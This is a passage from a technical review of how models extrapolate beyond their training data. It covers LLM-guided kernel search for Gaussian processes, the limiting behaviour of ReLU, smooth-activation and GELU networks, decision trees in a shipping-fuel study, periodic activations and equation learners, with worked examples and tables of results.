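| Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
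| Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.056 |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.050 |

Training error was a poor guide to test error. On the Mauna Loa record, BoxLM's training error was about a tenth of the squared exponential's, but its test error was nearly seven times as large. On the airline data, the system of Lee and colleagues with Qwen2.5-VL fitted the training data worse than any other Gaussian process in the table but had the second-lowest test error.

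In Lee and colleagues' test, the Automatic Statistician did worse on the airline series than the plain squared exponential it was designed to replace, which contradicts the earlier reports. But they used a different program, which searched for five rounds instead of the original's ten and left the rational quadratic out of its base kernels. The result shows that the success of a kernel search depends on its implementation, and is weak evidence against the original program. The comparison with ARIMA, a classical family of forecasting models, is also lopsided, because Lee and colleagues used a version without the seasonal terms that the family's "airline model" includes.

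They also removed each component in turn. On the airline series, the test MSE was 0.0029 when the vision model only proposed kernels and 0.0028 with the visual judge added. On Mauna Loa, the judge reduced the MSE from 0.0198 to 0.0032. The judge gives high marks to forecasts that continue the pattern and low marks to those that flatten or become much less certain. This builds the assumption that patterns continue into the choice of model, which is bound to help on two series whose patterns did continue. The good scores are therefore no evidence that the assumption would hold for another series. Both series, and the kernels that people recommend for them, are also very probably in GPT-4o's training data.

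Two papers from 2026 report practical difficulties with searches of this kind. In *The Kernel Manifold*, a search that used GPT-4o-mini to combine and alter kernels was highly sensitive to the probability of an alteration. *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* let language models write new formulas instead of combining known kernels, and some of the formulas were not valid kernels. A valid kernel never gives a negative variance for any weighted sum of the curve's values, but an arbitrary formula easily can.

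Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026), in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, found that between 22% and 58% of kernels that language models had written freely passed numerical checks on random inputs but then failed at other scales or with more inputs. In their system, a coding agent writes only a component, such as a function φ that turns a date into a list of numbers. Fixed code then assembles the kernel as the product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), which is valid for any φ that depends only on the date and the parameters. A complete search takes about 100 language model calls and half an hour.

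Suwandi and colleagues tested whether a single kernel would work on new series without further changes. The agents searched for the kernel using monthly NOAA records of CO2, methane and nitrous oxide, and the researchers selected the best one using other stretches of the same records. They then tested it on 48-month forecasts of three gases not used in the search: sulphur hexafluoride and the refrigerants CFC-11 and CFC-12. Because CO2 was used in both the search and the selection, its scores are not test results. The study did not include a test on airline data.

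The winning kernel adds a constant and a set of slow sine waves to a Matérn kernel. On the three search gases it matched AutoGP, a program that works out a new kernel for every stretch of data. The two refrigerants were a harder test because their concentrations rise and then fall, which no gas in the search had done. Some forecasts also ran backwards in time. Where the curve turned within the 48 test months, the squared exponential kernel continued the training trend with a narrow band and missed the turn. The winning kernel flattened out, and its wider band contained the observations. The winning kernel ranked first among 58 candidates on both refrigerants, and the candidate that did best on sulphur hexafluoride did worse than it on every stretch of the refrigerant records.

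## What neural networks and decision trees predict past the edge of their data

A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel returns to its prior mean past the data, as can be derived from the kernel. Neural networks and decision trees also make default predictions there, but the modeller never writes them down. These predictions depend on how a network's units or a tree's cells behave when an input becomes very large.

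### Straight lines from ReLU networks

With one input and one hidden layer, a ReLU network computes

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\; w_i x + b_i).$$

Each unit switches on or off at one point, $x = -b_i/w_i$. Between neighbouring switching points the same units stay on, and a sum of straight lines is a straight line, so the graph of f is a chain of straight pieces. With finitely many units, there is a last switching point on each side. To the right of the last one, only units with positive $w_i$ are on, and the slope stays at the sum of their $a_i w_i$ however far x goes. Deeper ReLU networks also produce chains of finitely many straight pieces.

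Suppose a network has to fit y = x² at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Four units are enough to match all five points:

$$f(x) = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x) + 2\max(0,x-1) + 2\max(0,-x-1).$$

Between 1 and 2 the slope is 1 + 2 = 3, and no unit switches after that, so the network computes 3x − 2 for every x above 1. A larger network with a bend every 0.1 instead of every 1 needs 40 units, and its last segment, from 1.9 to 2, has a slope of 3.9.

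| x | x² | 4 units | Gap | 40 units | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| worst point between −2 and 2 | | | 0.25 | | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 | 19.6 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 72 | 35.2 | 64.8 |

Using ten times as many units reduces the largest error inside the range by a factor of 100, but the error at x = 10 by only a tenth. As the number of units grows, the last segment approaches the tangent at x = 2, which is off by 64 at x = 10.

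The slope of the last segment can also come from a small fluctuation at the edge of the data. The airline counts rose from 271 thousand in November 1956 to 306 thousand in December. A ReLU network with the month number as its only input, and enough units to join all the monthly values up to that point, would keep adding 35 thousand passengers a month. It would forecast almost two million for December 1960, but the actual count was 432 thousand. A smaller network that could follow only the trend would forecast far better, although its training error would be higher.

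Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured how more data affects networks of a fixed size. They fitted x² between −3 and 3 with twelve hidden units, using 5, 10, 25 and then 150 evenly spaced points. The number of bends the trained networks used rose only from 10 to 12, while the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places, but it could not change the form of the outermost pieces.

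Linear extrapolation is sometimes correct. The function |x| is two straight lines that meet at 0, and a ReLU network trained on an interval around 0 continues it with almost no error. Rocha and colleagues add that the data must contain every bend of the true function. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it was trained on only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

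### How soon the line begins

That a finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear tells a forecaster little, since the last bend could lie far beyond any input of interest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a result about the rate. They considered a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and any number of inputs, trained with squared error. Take a direction v and move outwards from the origin along it, so that the input is tv with t growing. Then there is a fixed slope $\beta_v$ such that, for any step h > 0,

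$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \varepsilon$$

once t is of the order of 1/ε. Going ten times as far out makes the remaining deviation from a straight line about ten times smaller. The slope can differ from one direction to another, and both it and the constant hidden in "of the order of" depend on the training data.

The proof assumes what specialists call the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. Such a network makes the same predictions as a Gaussian process forecast without noise, $\mathbf{k}_*^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}$, with the kernel

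$$k(x,x') = c\;\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\left(x^\top x' + (w^\top x)(w^\top x')\right)\mathbf{1}\{w^\top x \ge 0\}\,\mathbf{1}\{w^\top x' \ge 0\}\right],$$

where w is a random vector of independent standard normal numbers and the two indicators pick out the units that are on for both inputs.

The straight line comes from how this kernel scales. Doubling x doubles both products and leaves the indicators unchanged, so the kernel doubles too. If the units have no constant terms, the forecast along any ray from the origin is exactly linear. Constant terms act like one more input fixed at 1, so the input becomes (tv, 1). The slope of the forecast depends only on the direction of this longer vector. For a v of length 1, that direction differs from its limit by an angle of about 1/t, which gives the rate in the theorem. Unlike the squared exponential kernel, which fades with distance, this kernel keeps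 growing.

Xu and colleagues trained ordinary finite networks of various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range and always found an R² above 0.99. An R² that high is easy to reach over a short range, since even x² has an R² of 0.993 between 2 and 4. It is harder to reach over a longer range, and the R² of x² falls to 0.957 between 1 and 10. The networks' errors on known target functions are more informative. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, but they extrapolated linear functions well across many settings. With suitable settings, they also extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

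Even when the target is linear, the training data must cover the right directions. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same regime, the network converges to the true linear function as the amount of data grows if the region the data come from includes a connected part that has points in every direction from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. Errors became much larger when they restricted some inputs to positive values or held one input constant.

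A network with one input and no constant terms in its units needs training data on both sides of zero, even to learn y = x. A unit that is on at x = 1 is off at x = −1, so the kernel between a positive and a negative input is zero. A network trained only on positive inputs therefore outputs 0 for every negative x. A linear regression has less freedom and would recover the line from two points. For a series with time as its only input, the modeller can put data on both sides of zero by counting time from the middle of the training range.

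### Networks with smooth activation functions

The hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid, a similar S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, level off on both sides, and networks made from them do the same. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved this for networks of any depth with one input and one output. If the training data lie between a and b, there are constants $f_\infty^+$, C and κ > 0 such that

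$$|f(x) - f_\infty^+| \le C\,e^{-\kappa (x-b)} \quad\text{as } x \to +\infty,$$

and a corresponding bound holds to the left of a, usually with a different limit.

The proof goes layer by layer. A first-layer unit receives wx + b, which grows without limit unless w is zero, and the hyperbolic tangent of a large number z is within $2e^{-2|z|}$ of ±1. The first layer's outputs therefore approach constants exponentially fast. The next layer receives these constants plus an exponentially small remainder, which stays exponentially small all the way to the output because neither activation function is ever steeper than 1.

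The theorem describes the limit as x goes to infinity. The paper's main text makes a looser claim, that the network flattens as it approaches the border of the training data. The proof does not establish this, and it is not generally true. The rate κ depends on the fitted weights. A unit tanh(0.1x) is 0.29 at x = 3, 0.76 at x = 10 and 0.995 at x = 30, so if the training range ends at 3, most of the unit's rise from 0 toward 1 happens outside it. In the experiments of Rocha and colleagues, a sigmoid network fitted to x² between −3 and 3 levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, above the value of 9 that x² takes at the edges of the training range.

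Dakhmouche and Gorji measured extrapolation error in small sigmoid networks, whose predictions approach a constant far from the training data. On a sine wave the MSE was 1.17, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere, as that gives an MSE of at most 1 on a wave of height 1. On a hyperbolic tangent, which also levels off, it was 0.0018. Adding together subnetworks of different depths reduced the error on the sine to 0.08 but raised it on the hyperbolic tangent to 0.0076. A sum of networks that each approach a constant also approaches a constant, so the improvement on the sine cannot last as the forecast moves further out. On a series of electricity data, the same change reduced the MSE from 15.0 to 11.5 in the shortest test window but only from 12.2 to 12.0 in the longest.

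Many current networks, including most transformers, use the GELU activation function or a close relative. GELU(z) is zΦ(z), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to 0 when z is large and negative. One might expect a GELU network to run off to infinity on one side and flatten on the other. Rocha and colleagues found that it usually runs off on both. Two units with opposite input weights show the reason:

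$$x\,\Phi(x) + (-x)\,\Phi(-x) = x\,\bigl(2\Phi(x) - 1\bigr),$$

which is close to |x| when x is far from 0 in either direction. Each unit supplies one side.

Their GELU network with 64 hidden units, fitted to x² between −3 and 3, had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. Far from the data, its slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the slopes of x² at the edges of the data, ±6. At x = 200 the network's output was about 1,100, whereas x² is 40,000. Of 15 networks with 4 to 128 units, 14 diverged on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights, so its left side flattened. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed the parabola better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did, so it would have ranked first in a short extrapolation test.

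### Decision trees and the shipping study

A regression tree divides the inputs into cells by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the year is later than 1954, and predicts the average training output in each cell. Because all the thresholds are inside the training range, every input beyond the range lands in an outermost cell, and the tree returns the value it learned at the edge. A random forest averages many trees, and gradient boosting adds up many small ones, so their predictions also stay constant once an input has passed the last threshold.

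A decision tree trained on the airline counts to the end of 1956, with the year and the month of the year as inputs, and split until each leaf holds one observation, repeats the 1956 values every year after that. This happens because any later July, for example, falls on the same side of every year split as July 1956. The tree's forecast is therefore the same as the seasonal-naive forecast, which has an MSE of 9,565. No tree or random forest could follow the trend far, because its predictions are averages of training outputs and cannot exceed the largest of them. The highest count up to 1956 was 413 thousand, and the count for July 1960 was 622 thousand.

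In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) examined whether this behaviour explains errors in a real application. They predicted the yearly fuel consumption of cargo ships from tracking data and ship characteristics, using 2,443 yearly records of dry bulk carriers from 2019 to 2021. Physics provides a benchmark because the engine power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed. Sailing 10% slower over the same distance takes 11% longer, so the main engine should burn about 19% less fuel at sea.

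When Kasahara and colleagues held back the smallest quarter and the largest quarter of the ships from training, the tree-based models tended to predict too much fuel for the smallest ships and too little for the largest. Models that return the value at the edge of their training data would make these errors, because larger ships burn more fuel. When trained on dry bulk carriers and tested on the faster container ships, the tree-based models again predicted far too little. Rescaling the engineering formula with two fitted numbers gave errors of only a few percent.

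To estimate the effect of a policy that changes ship speeds, Kasahara and colleagues adjusted all speeds at sea by between −20% and +10% and used each model to predict the new total fuel use. The machine-learning models without an engineering formula had predicted total fuel for a held-out year to within a few percent, but their predictions barely changed with speed. This is enough to reverse a cost-benefit analysis, because slowing down saves more in fuel and carbon than the longer voyages cost under the benchmark response, but not under a flat one.

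Two checks suggest that edge values explain only a small part of the flat response. In one, Kasahara and colleagues replaced the reported fuel with the fuel computed from the engineering formula, so the true response was known and the data had no measurement error. The linear models recovered the benchmark exactly, since the computed value was among their inputs. Gradient boosting departed from it towards the ends of the speed range. Random forests departed much less, and neither departed enough to explain the flat response.

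Kasahara and colleagues also measured how far each adjusted record lay from the training data, allowing for correlations among the inputs. Even at 20% lower speeds, only 10% of the records lay beyond the distance that 5% of the training records exceed, compared with at least 90% in the test across ship types. Most of the speed experiment therefore took place inside or near the training data. The models' response to speed was wrong there too, and low errors on yearly totals had not revealed it. The researchers also examined measurement error and the nonlinearity of their equations, but these did not fully explain the error.

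### Drift towards a constant

Image and text models, which have thousands of inputs, usually seem to default to a constant rather than a straight line or an edge value. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the outputs often drift towards this constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which is the mean of the training outputs for squared error and the frequency of each class for a classifier.

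Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks and transformers on eight data sets with three loss functions, then tested them on inputs such as blurred or noisy images, sketches of objects that the training photographs had shown, and reviews by new customers. They used a classifier to measure how unfamiliar each test set was, as Fries and colleagues later did. The more easily the classifier could tell the test set from the training data, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the constant. The comparison on customer reviews favours the hypothesis by design, because it included only test reviews that the network had misclassified. A network's outputs are probably less confident on its mistakes than on other reviews, and so nearer the class frequencies.

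The weights in each layer of a trained network respond mainly to a small set of patterns that the training inputs share. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until mostly the network's constant terms remain. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction. They observed the shrinking signal in small digit classifiers and a large ImageNet model, and proved a version of it for deep ReLU networks without constant terms in the hidden layers.

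This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found that ReLU networks run off along straight lines, but the two results are about different movements of the input. Xu and colleagues fix a direction and increase the distance. A rotated or blurred photograph has pixel values of ordinary size in an unfamiliar arrangement, and the proof by Kang and colleagues likewise assumes inputs of limited length. The network

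$$f(x_1,x_2) = 5 + \max(0,x_1) - \max(0,-x_1)$$

behaves in both ways. Suppose the training inputs had $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1$ between −1 and 1, with an average output of 5. Turning the input from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes the output from 6 to 5, the average. Stretching it from (1, 0) to (10, 0) changes the output from 6 to 15. The slope $\beta_v$ in the theorem depends on the direction and can be close to zero in directions that the training data did not use.

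Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results differently. They point out that a classifier's probabilities cannot diverge, that many networks contain normalization layers which keep the signal bounded, and that high-dimensional inputs can leave a network's output depending on little more than its constant terms. Normalization can't be essential, because Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without normalization layers. Bounded outputs can't be the whole explanation either. Some of Kang and colleagues' networks predicted a mean and a standard deviation, and the predicted standard deviation increased with unfamiliar inputs, as it should if the output is moving towards the best constant.

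Outputs sometimes move away from the constant instead. This happens with digits that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier, which produce a stronger signal than normal digits. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the image led to the usual drift toward the constant, but adding speckled noise led to higher and higher age estimates. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

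Where the drift occurs, a designer can choose what the network drifts towards. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for naming each of ten classes, with +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The average reward for naming any class is −3.5, so a network that drifts towards the averages declines more often as the images get noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never declined.

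Extreme weather combines unfamiliar inputs with outputs larger than any in the training data. In 2025, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on records from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version without any category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones and tested it on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. It forecast global weather about as accurately as the version trained on the full data, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast the strongest ones accurately. Versions that lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin showed some skill at forecasting them in that basin, so the network could transfer what it had learned about strong storms from one region to another.

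### Bayesian neural networks on the CO2 record

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, so it produces an uncertainty band as a Gaussian process does. The modeller chooses a distribution for the weights before seeing the data, usually an independent bell curve for each, and the data then narrow it. Calculating the result exactly takes too much computation for networks of useful size. A common approximation, Bayes by Backprop, keeps the weights independent and adjusts the mean and width of each bell curve.

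It is hard to tell what a Gaussian prior on every weight of a neural network assumes about the network's forecasts. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead puts the prior on the function the network computes, so the modeller can choose, for example, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel. Training rewards the network for fitting the data and penalises it when its distribution over functions differs from the prior. Comparing whole functions is impossible in practice, so the method compares their values at a limited number of inputs, some from the training data and others drawn at random from the region where the modeller wants predictions.

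Both methods used the same network, with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. They trained it on the Mauna Loa record from 1958 to 2003 and forecast 2004 to 2048. The network's inputs were the date and a sine wave with a period of one year, so it did not have to learn a yearly cycle from the date alone. For the function-space method, the assumed distribution was a Gaussian process with a kernel of the kind Rasmussen and Williams had built for this series.

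Bayes by Backprop still missed the yearly cycle and gave no meaningful uncertainty band. The function-space network closely matched the Gaussian process, predicting a rising trend and a yearly cycle with a sensible uncertainty band. This comparison is a judgement from a plot, without error scores. When the paper appeared, measurements existed for only about a third of the 45 forecast years.

Bayes by Backprop probably failed because of its approximation rather than because of a flaw in Bayesian networks in general. In a simpler experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 500 units on 20 noisy points from a sine wave. Bayes by Backprop could not fit even the training points. When they reduced the weight of its penalty term to a thousandth, it fitted the points but still did not continue the wave. Its errors on ordinary random splits also became much worse in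 large networks. On a power plant data set, its root mean squared error rose from 4.1 with one hidden layer of 100 units to 17.2 with five layers of 500, while the function-space method's error fell from 4.1 to 3.5.

In the sine experiment, the function-space network continued the wave when the assumed distribution had a periodic kernel, but not when it had only a squared exponential kernel. In both cases it closely followed the corresponding Gaussian process. Sun and colleagues attribute the extrapolation to the assumed distribution and not to the ReLU network, which has no periodicity built in.

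In the CO2 experiment, the comparison points came from the whole period between 1958 and 2048. Training therefore used the Gaussian process's assumptions about the years after 2003, but no measurements from those years. Because there were no comparison points after 2048, nothing in the training would keep the network close to the Gaussian process beyond that year. The network's forecast for any given time of year would eventually follow a straight line.

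## How built-in assumptions make correct extrapolation possible

Sun and colleagues got a ReLU network to continue the yearly CO2 cycle by giving it a prior with a periodic kernel. Modellers can also build in such an assumption more directly, by transforming the inputs before fitting, using units that already have the expected shape, or restricting the model to short formulas. These choices may barely change the error inside the training range but still determine whether the forecast outside it is right.

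### Transforming the inputs

A feature map transforms the inputs before they reach the model. Aguilar and colleagues tested one with a network of five hidden layers, each with 256 hyperbolic tangent units. They trained it on noise-free values of sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. They measured the average absolute error as a percentage of the average absolute true value, so predicting zero everywhere scores 100%. With x as the input, the error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. With (sin x, cos x) as the input, the same architecture had an error of 0.3% in both regions.

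The pair (sin x, cos x) gives the position of a point that has turned through the angle x on a circle of radius 1. Inputs of 4 and 4 − 2π (about −2.28) give the same position. Because the training inputs cover the whole circle, every test input lands near training data. Extrapolation along the number line therefore becomes interpolation on the circle, however large x is.

For the airline series, the corresponding map turns the month number t into sin(2πt/12) and cos(2πt/12), which are the same for July 1960 as for July 1956. A model with only these two inputs would predict the same twelve values every year. To follow the trend, it needs another input, such as the year, which still falls outside the training range when the model extrapolates.

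With the right map, a far simpler model than a network is enough. Any wave with the right period is a weighted sum of the two inputs,

$$A\sin(x+\phi) = (A\cos\phi)\sin x + (A\sin\phi)\cos x,$$

so a linear fit has to find only two numbers. Aguilar and colleagues repeated the comparison on other targets, some of which call for a transformation of the output as well. The table gives errors outside the training range.

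| Target | Transformation | Network, raw data | Network, transformed data | Linear fit, transformed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | sin x and cos x | 155.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| x² | logarithms of x and y | 85.1% | 83.3% | 3.2% |
| 4^(x−1) | logarithm of y | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.8% |
| Orbital periods of exoplanets | logarithms of all quantities | 79.0% | 60.9% | 3.8% |
| Chemical reaction rates | products of concentrations | 24.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |

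All of these models had errors below 7% inside the training range. The transformation greatly helped the network only for the sine. A logarithm compresses large inputs but doesn't bring them back into the training range. In the second row, log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in the training data and up to 2.30 in the test data, so the network still has to extrapolate. The linear fit extrapolates correctly because the relationship is a straight line in these coordinates.

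The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2, the ends of the training range. At x = 10, the end of the test range, they are 100 and 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues fitted noisy data from each function using two transformations, one suited to each function. A linear fit to the logarithms of x and y predicted x² even when the exponential had produced the data, with an error within 5.6%, compared with 3.2% when the data came from x². The forecast therefore depended on the transformation and hardly at all on which function had produced the data, although the right transformation fit better inside the training range, with errors of about 1%, compared with 3% for the other.

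The exoplanet test uses real observations. Kepler's third law, in a form that includes the mass M of the star, gives a planet's orbital period T as

$$\log T = 1.5\log a - 0.5\log M,$$

where a is the average distance from the star in astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun), T is in years and M is in solar masses. Aguilar and colleagues trained on 1,881 planets closer than 0.5 units and tested on 481 planets out to 20 units. The linear fit found exponents of 1.493 and −0.493. Over a fortyfold increase in distance, an exponent of 1.493 instead of 1.5 changes the predicted period by less than 3%. This is a weaker rediscovery of the law than it seems, because for most known exoplanets astronomers measure the period and then use Kepler's law to calculate the distance.

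The chemical example follows the law of mass action, by which a reaction's rate is proportional to the product of the concentrations. For two substances,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F - Bx_i - Rx_ix_j,$$

where F is the inflow, B the rate of outflow and R the rate of reaction. With 1, $x_i$ and $x_ix_j$ as inputs, the equation is linear, and the fit recovered F, B and R to machine precision. The data were simulated without noise, and those three inputs were exactly the terms of the true equation, so success was guaranteed.

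Given the same input features, a neural network sometimes extrapolates better than a linear model. Aguilar and colleagues also tested the target sin x cos 2x, with the sines and cosines of x and 2x as inputs. This target equals ½(sin 3x − sin x), which no weighted sum of those inputs can produce, and the linear model had an error of about 82% outside the training range. The network can form products of its inputs, and its error was 2.5%.

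Sequence models show the same dependence on the inputs. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues gave each position in a sequence one of 256 labels, using a random table that repeated after a fixed number of steps. They trained a transformer and two state-space models (Mamba and S4D, which carry a running summary along the sequence) on four repetitions and tested them on the next two. With the sine and cosine of the position at the true period as inputs, all three had an error of at most 0.2%. With two standard position encodings, they were wrong on 96% to 99.5% of the test positions, compared with 99.6% for random guessing.

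A successful transformation doesn't prove that the theory behind it was needed. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image classifier to find tumours in tissue from three hospitals and tested it on tissue from a fourth, which stains its samples differently. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance, rose from 0.754 to 0.984 when they corrected the colours using a physical model of how dyes absorb light. Standardising the colours of every image without the physical model gave 0.987.

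### Periodic activation functions

A modeller who suspects a cycle but does not know its length cannot write down the right sine and cosine. An alternative is to build the network from periodic units and let training find the frequency. Liu, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proposed the activation function

$$\text{Snake}_a(z) = z + \frac{1}{a}\sin^2(az),$$

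which is a rising line with a ripple of period π/a. Its slope is 1 + sin(2az), which is never negative. Liu and colleagues wanted a function that never falls because networks of plain sine units are hard to train: shifting the input of a sine by 2π changes nothing, so training can settle in many different places. They proved that a Snake network with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonably smooth periodic function on the whole line, given enough units. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

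In their tests, a Snake network continued a sine wave with the right frequency and a slightly wrong height, and continued the weekly temperatures of the Japanese island Minamitorishima with the right period. ReLU and hyperbolic tangent networks did neither. The researchers also trained networks on 25 readings of one person's body temperature over ten days, none of them taken between midnight and 8 a.m. The Snake network predicted a daily low at about 4 a.m., which agrees with medical knowledge, but there were no later readings to check this prediction against.

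The most ambitious test used the Wilshire 5000, an index of the whole US stock market. Liu and colleagues trained on daily values from 1995 to January 2020 and tested on February to May 2020. The Snake network had the lowest MSE, 0.0089, against 0.0113 for a ReLU network and 0.0215 for the best ARIMA model, and it was the only method to predict a decline. They suggested that the network had learned the long-term business cycle. It also forecast a recession lasting until about early 2022, but the US recession ended in April 2020, and share prices rose to new records that year and the next. The pandemic caused the fall in the test period and could not have been predicted from any cycle in the earlier data, so the network's good score was probably luck.

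Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested such networks more systematically. They built periodic signals from square waves, sawtooth waves, sines and similar shapes, scaled them to between −1 and 1, trained on ten periods and tested on the five periods before and after. They compared Snake networks with recurrent networks, which predict each value from the preceding ones, and with an evolutionary search. The search trains a population of small networks, each with its own guess p at the period. Each network receives x for the trend and the remainder of x divided by p for the cycle. The search then picks new guesses between those of the networks with the lowest error on held-out training data and those of their neighbours. The table gives the MSE outside the training range.

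| Model | Periodic signal | With noise in training | With added trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake, fixed frequency | 0.375 | 0.391 | 0.441 |
| Snake, trainable frequency | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.498 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.026 |
| Evolutionary search (best version) | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.006 |

On the noise-free signals, a network of plain sine units also did better than Snake, with an MSE of 0.209. Belcak and Wattenhofer found that Snake networks often raised their frequencies and used the units as nearly straight lines to connect the training points. Even a single Snake unit, trained on data from another Snake unit with a slightly different frequency, rarely learned that frequency.

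A short calculation shows why frequencies are hard to learn by small steps. Suppose the data are a sine wave and the model is a sine wave of the same height, in step with the data at the middle of the training range. Over many cycles, the average squared error is close to

$$1 - \frac{\sin u}{u}, \qquad u = \pi n\,\delta,$$

where n is the number of cycles in the training range and δ is the relative error in the frequency. This curve slopes down to the correct answer only while u is between about −4.5 and 4.5. With ten cycles of data, the starting guess therefore has to be within about 14% of the true frequency, and with the 68 yearly cycles recorded at Mauna Loa it has to be within about 2%. More cycles determine the frequency more precisely but make it harder to find by gradual adjustment.

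This may also explain why Liu and colleagues reached a different ranking. They found that a Snake network did much better than a simple recurrent network on noisy data from sin(0.1x), but their 100 training points covered only about one and a half cycles, where almost any starting frequency would work. Wide networks also start with many different frequencies, and some may be close enough to the true one. In an experiment by Aguilar and colleagues with one input and trainable frequencies, the average error outside the training range over 100 runs was still 0.74, compared with 0.95 for the raw input and 0.004 for the correct sine and cosine.

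Later designs keep ordinary units alongside the periodic ones. *FAN* (2024), which introduced Fourier Analysis Networks, judged earlier attempts, Snake among them, to be heavily constrained in performance and range of application. As *SEMamba++* (2026), a paper on restoring damaged speech recordings, sets it out, a layer of this kind computes

$$\left[\cos(xW_p),\ \sin(xW_p),\ \sigma(B + xW)\right],$$

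where σ is an ordinary activation function and $W_p$, W and B are weights. The frequencies in $W_p$ are trainable, so the difficulty of finding them by small steps remains.

### Learning an equation

Equation learners assume that a short formula built from familiar operations generated the data, but they don't fix which formula. Martius and Lampert's *Extrapolation and learning equations* (2016) introduced one such network, the Equation Learner. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs. Some units then pass their sum on unchanged, some take its sine or cosine, and others multiply two sums together. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) describes this design and adds division. To compute sin(x² + y²), for example, the first layer multiplies x by x and y by y, and the second adds the results and takes the sine. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a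 penalty that pushes most of them to zero so that a readable formula remains.

When training finds the correct formula, the model extrapolates as well as the formula does, as an example in the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) shows. The review also plots forecasts that combine several learned equations. Outside the range of the data, the uncertainty in these forecasts follows the separate curves of the equations instead of forming a smooth band.

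*Estimating Calabi-Yau Hypersurface and Triangulation Counts with Equation Learners* (2018) applied the method to a problem whose formula was unknown: estimating how many ways there are to divide certain geometric shapes used in string theory. This number grows rapidly with the shape's complexity. On the most complex shapes outside its training region, an ordinary network predicted an average of 10.75 for the natural logarithm of the count, while the true average was 11.76. That difference corresponds to a count about 2.7 times too low. The Equation Learner extrapolated significantly better.

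In sparse regression, the modeller chooses the candidate terms in advance. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016, fits a weighted sum of candidate terms such as x, x² and xy, drops the terms with small weights and fits again. Aguilar and colleagues ran it on the exoplanets with different versions of distance and stellar mass as the starting variables.

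| Starting variables | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| log distance, log mass | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| log distance, mass | 5.3% | over 9,999% |
| distance, mass | 13.5% | 165.2% |
| distance, log mass | 30.9% | 99.9% |

The second row differs from the first only in the form of the star's mass, and its error inside the range is only slightly larger. A plain linear fit on the same two variables had an error of 14.1% outside the range, so SINDy's extra terms made a moderate error much larger. Aguilar and colleagues suggest using SINDy's error outside the range to spot unsuitable variables, and this worked well on their examples. This check requires observations from outside the range, so it is itself an extrapolation test.

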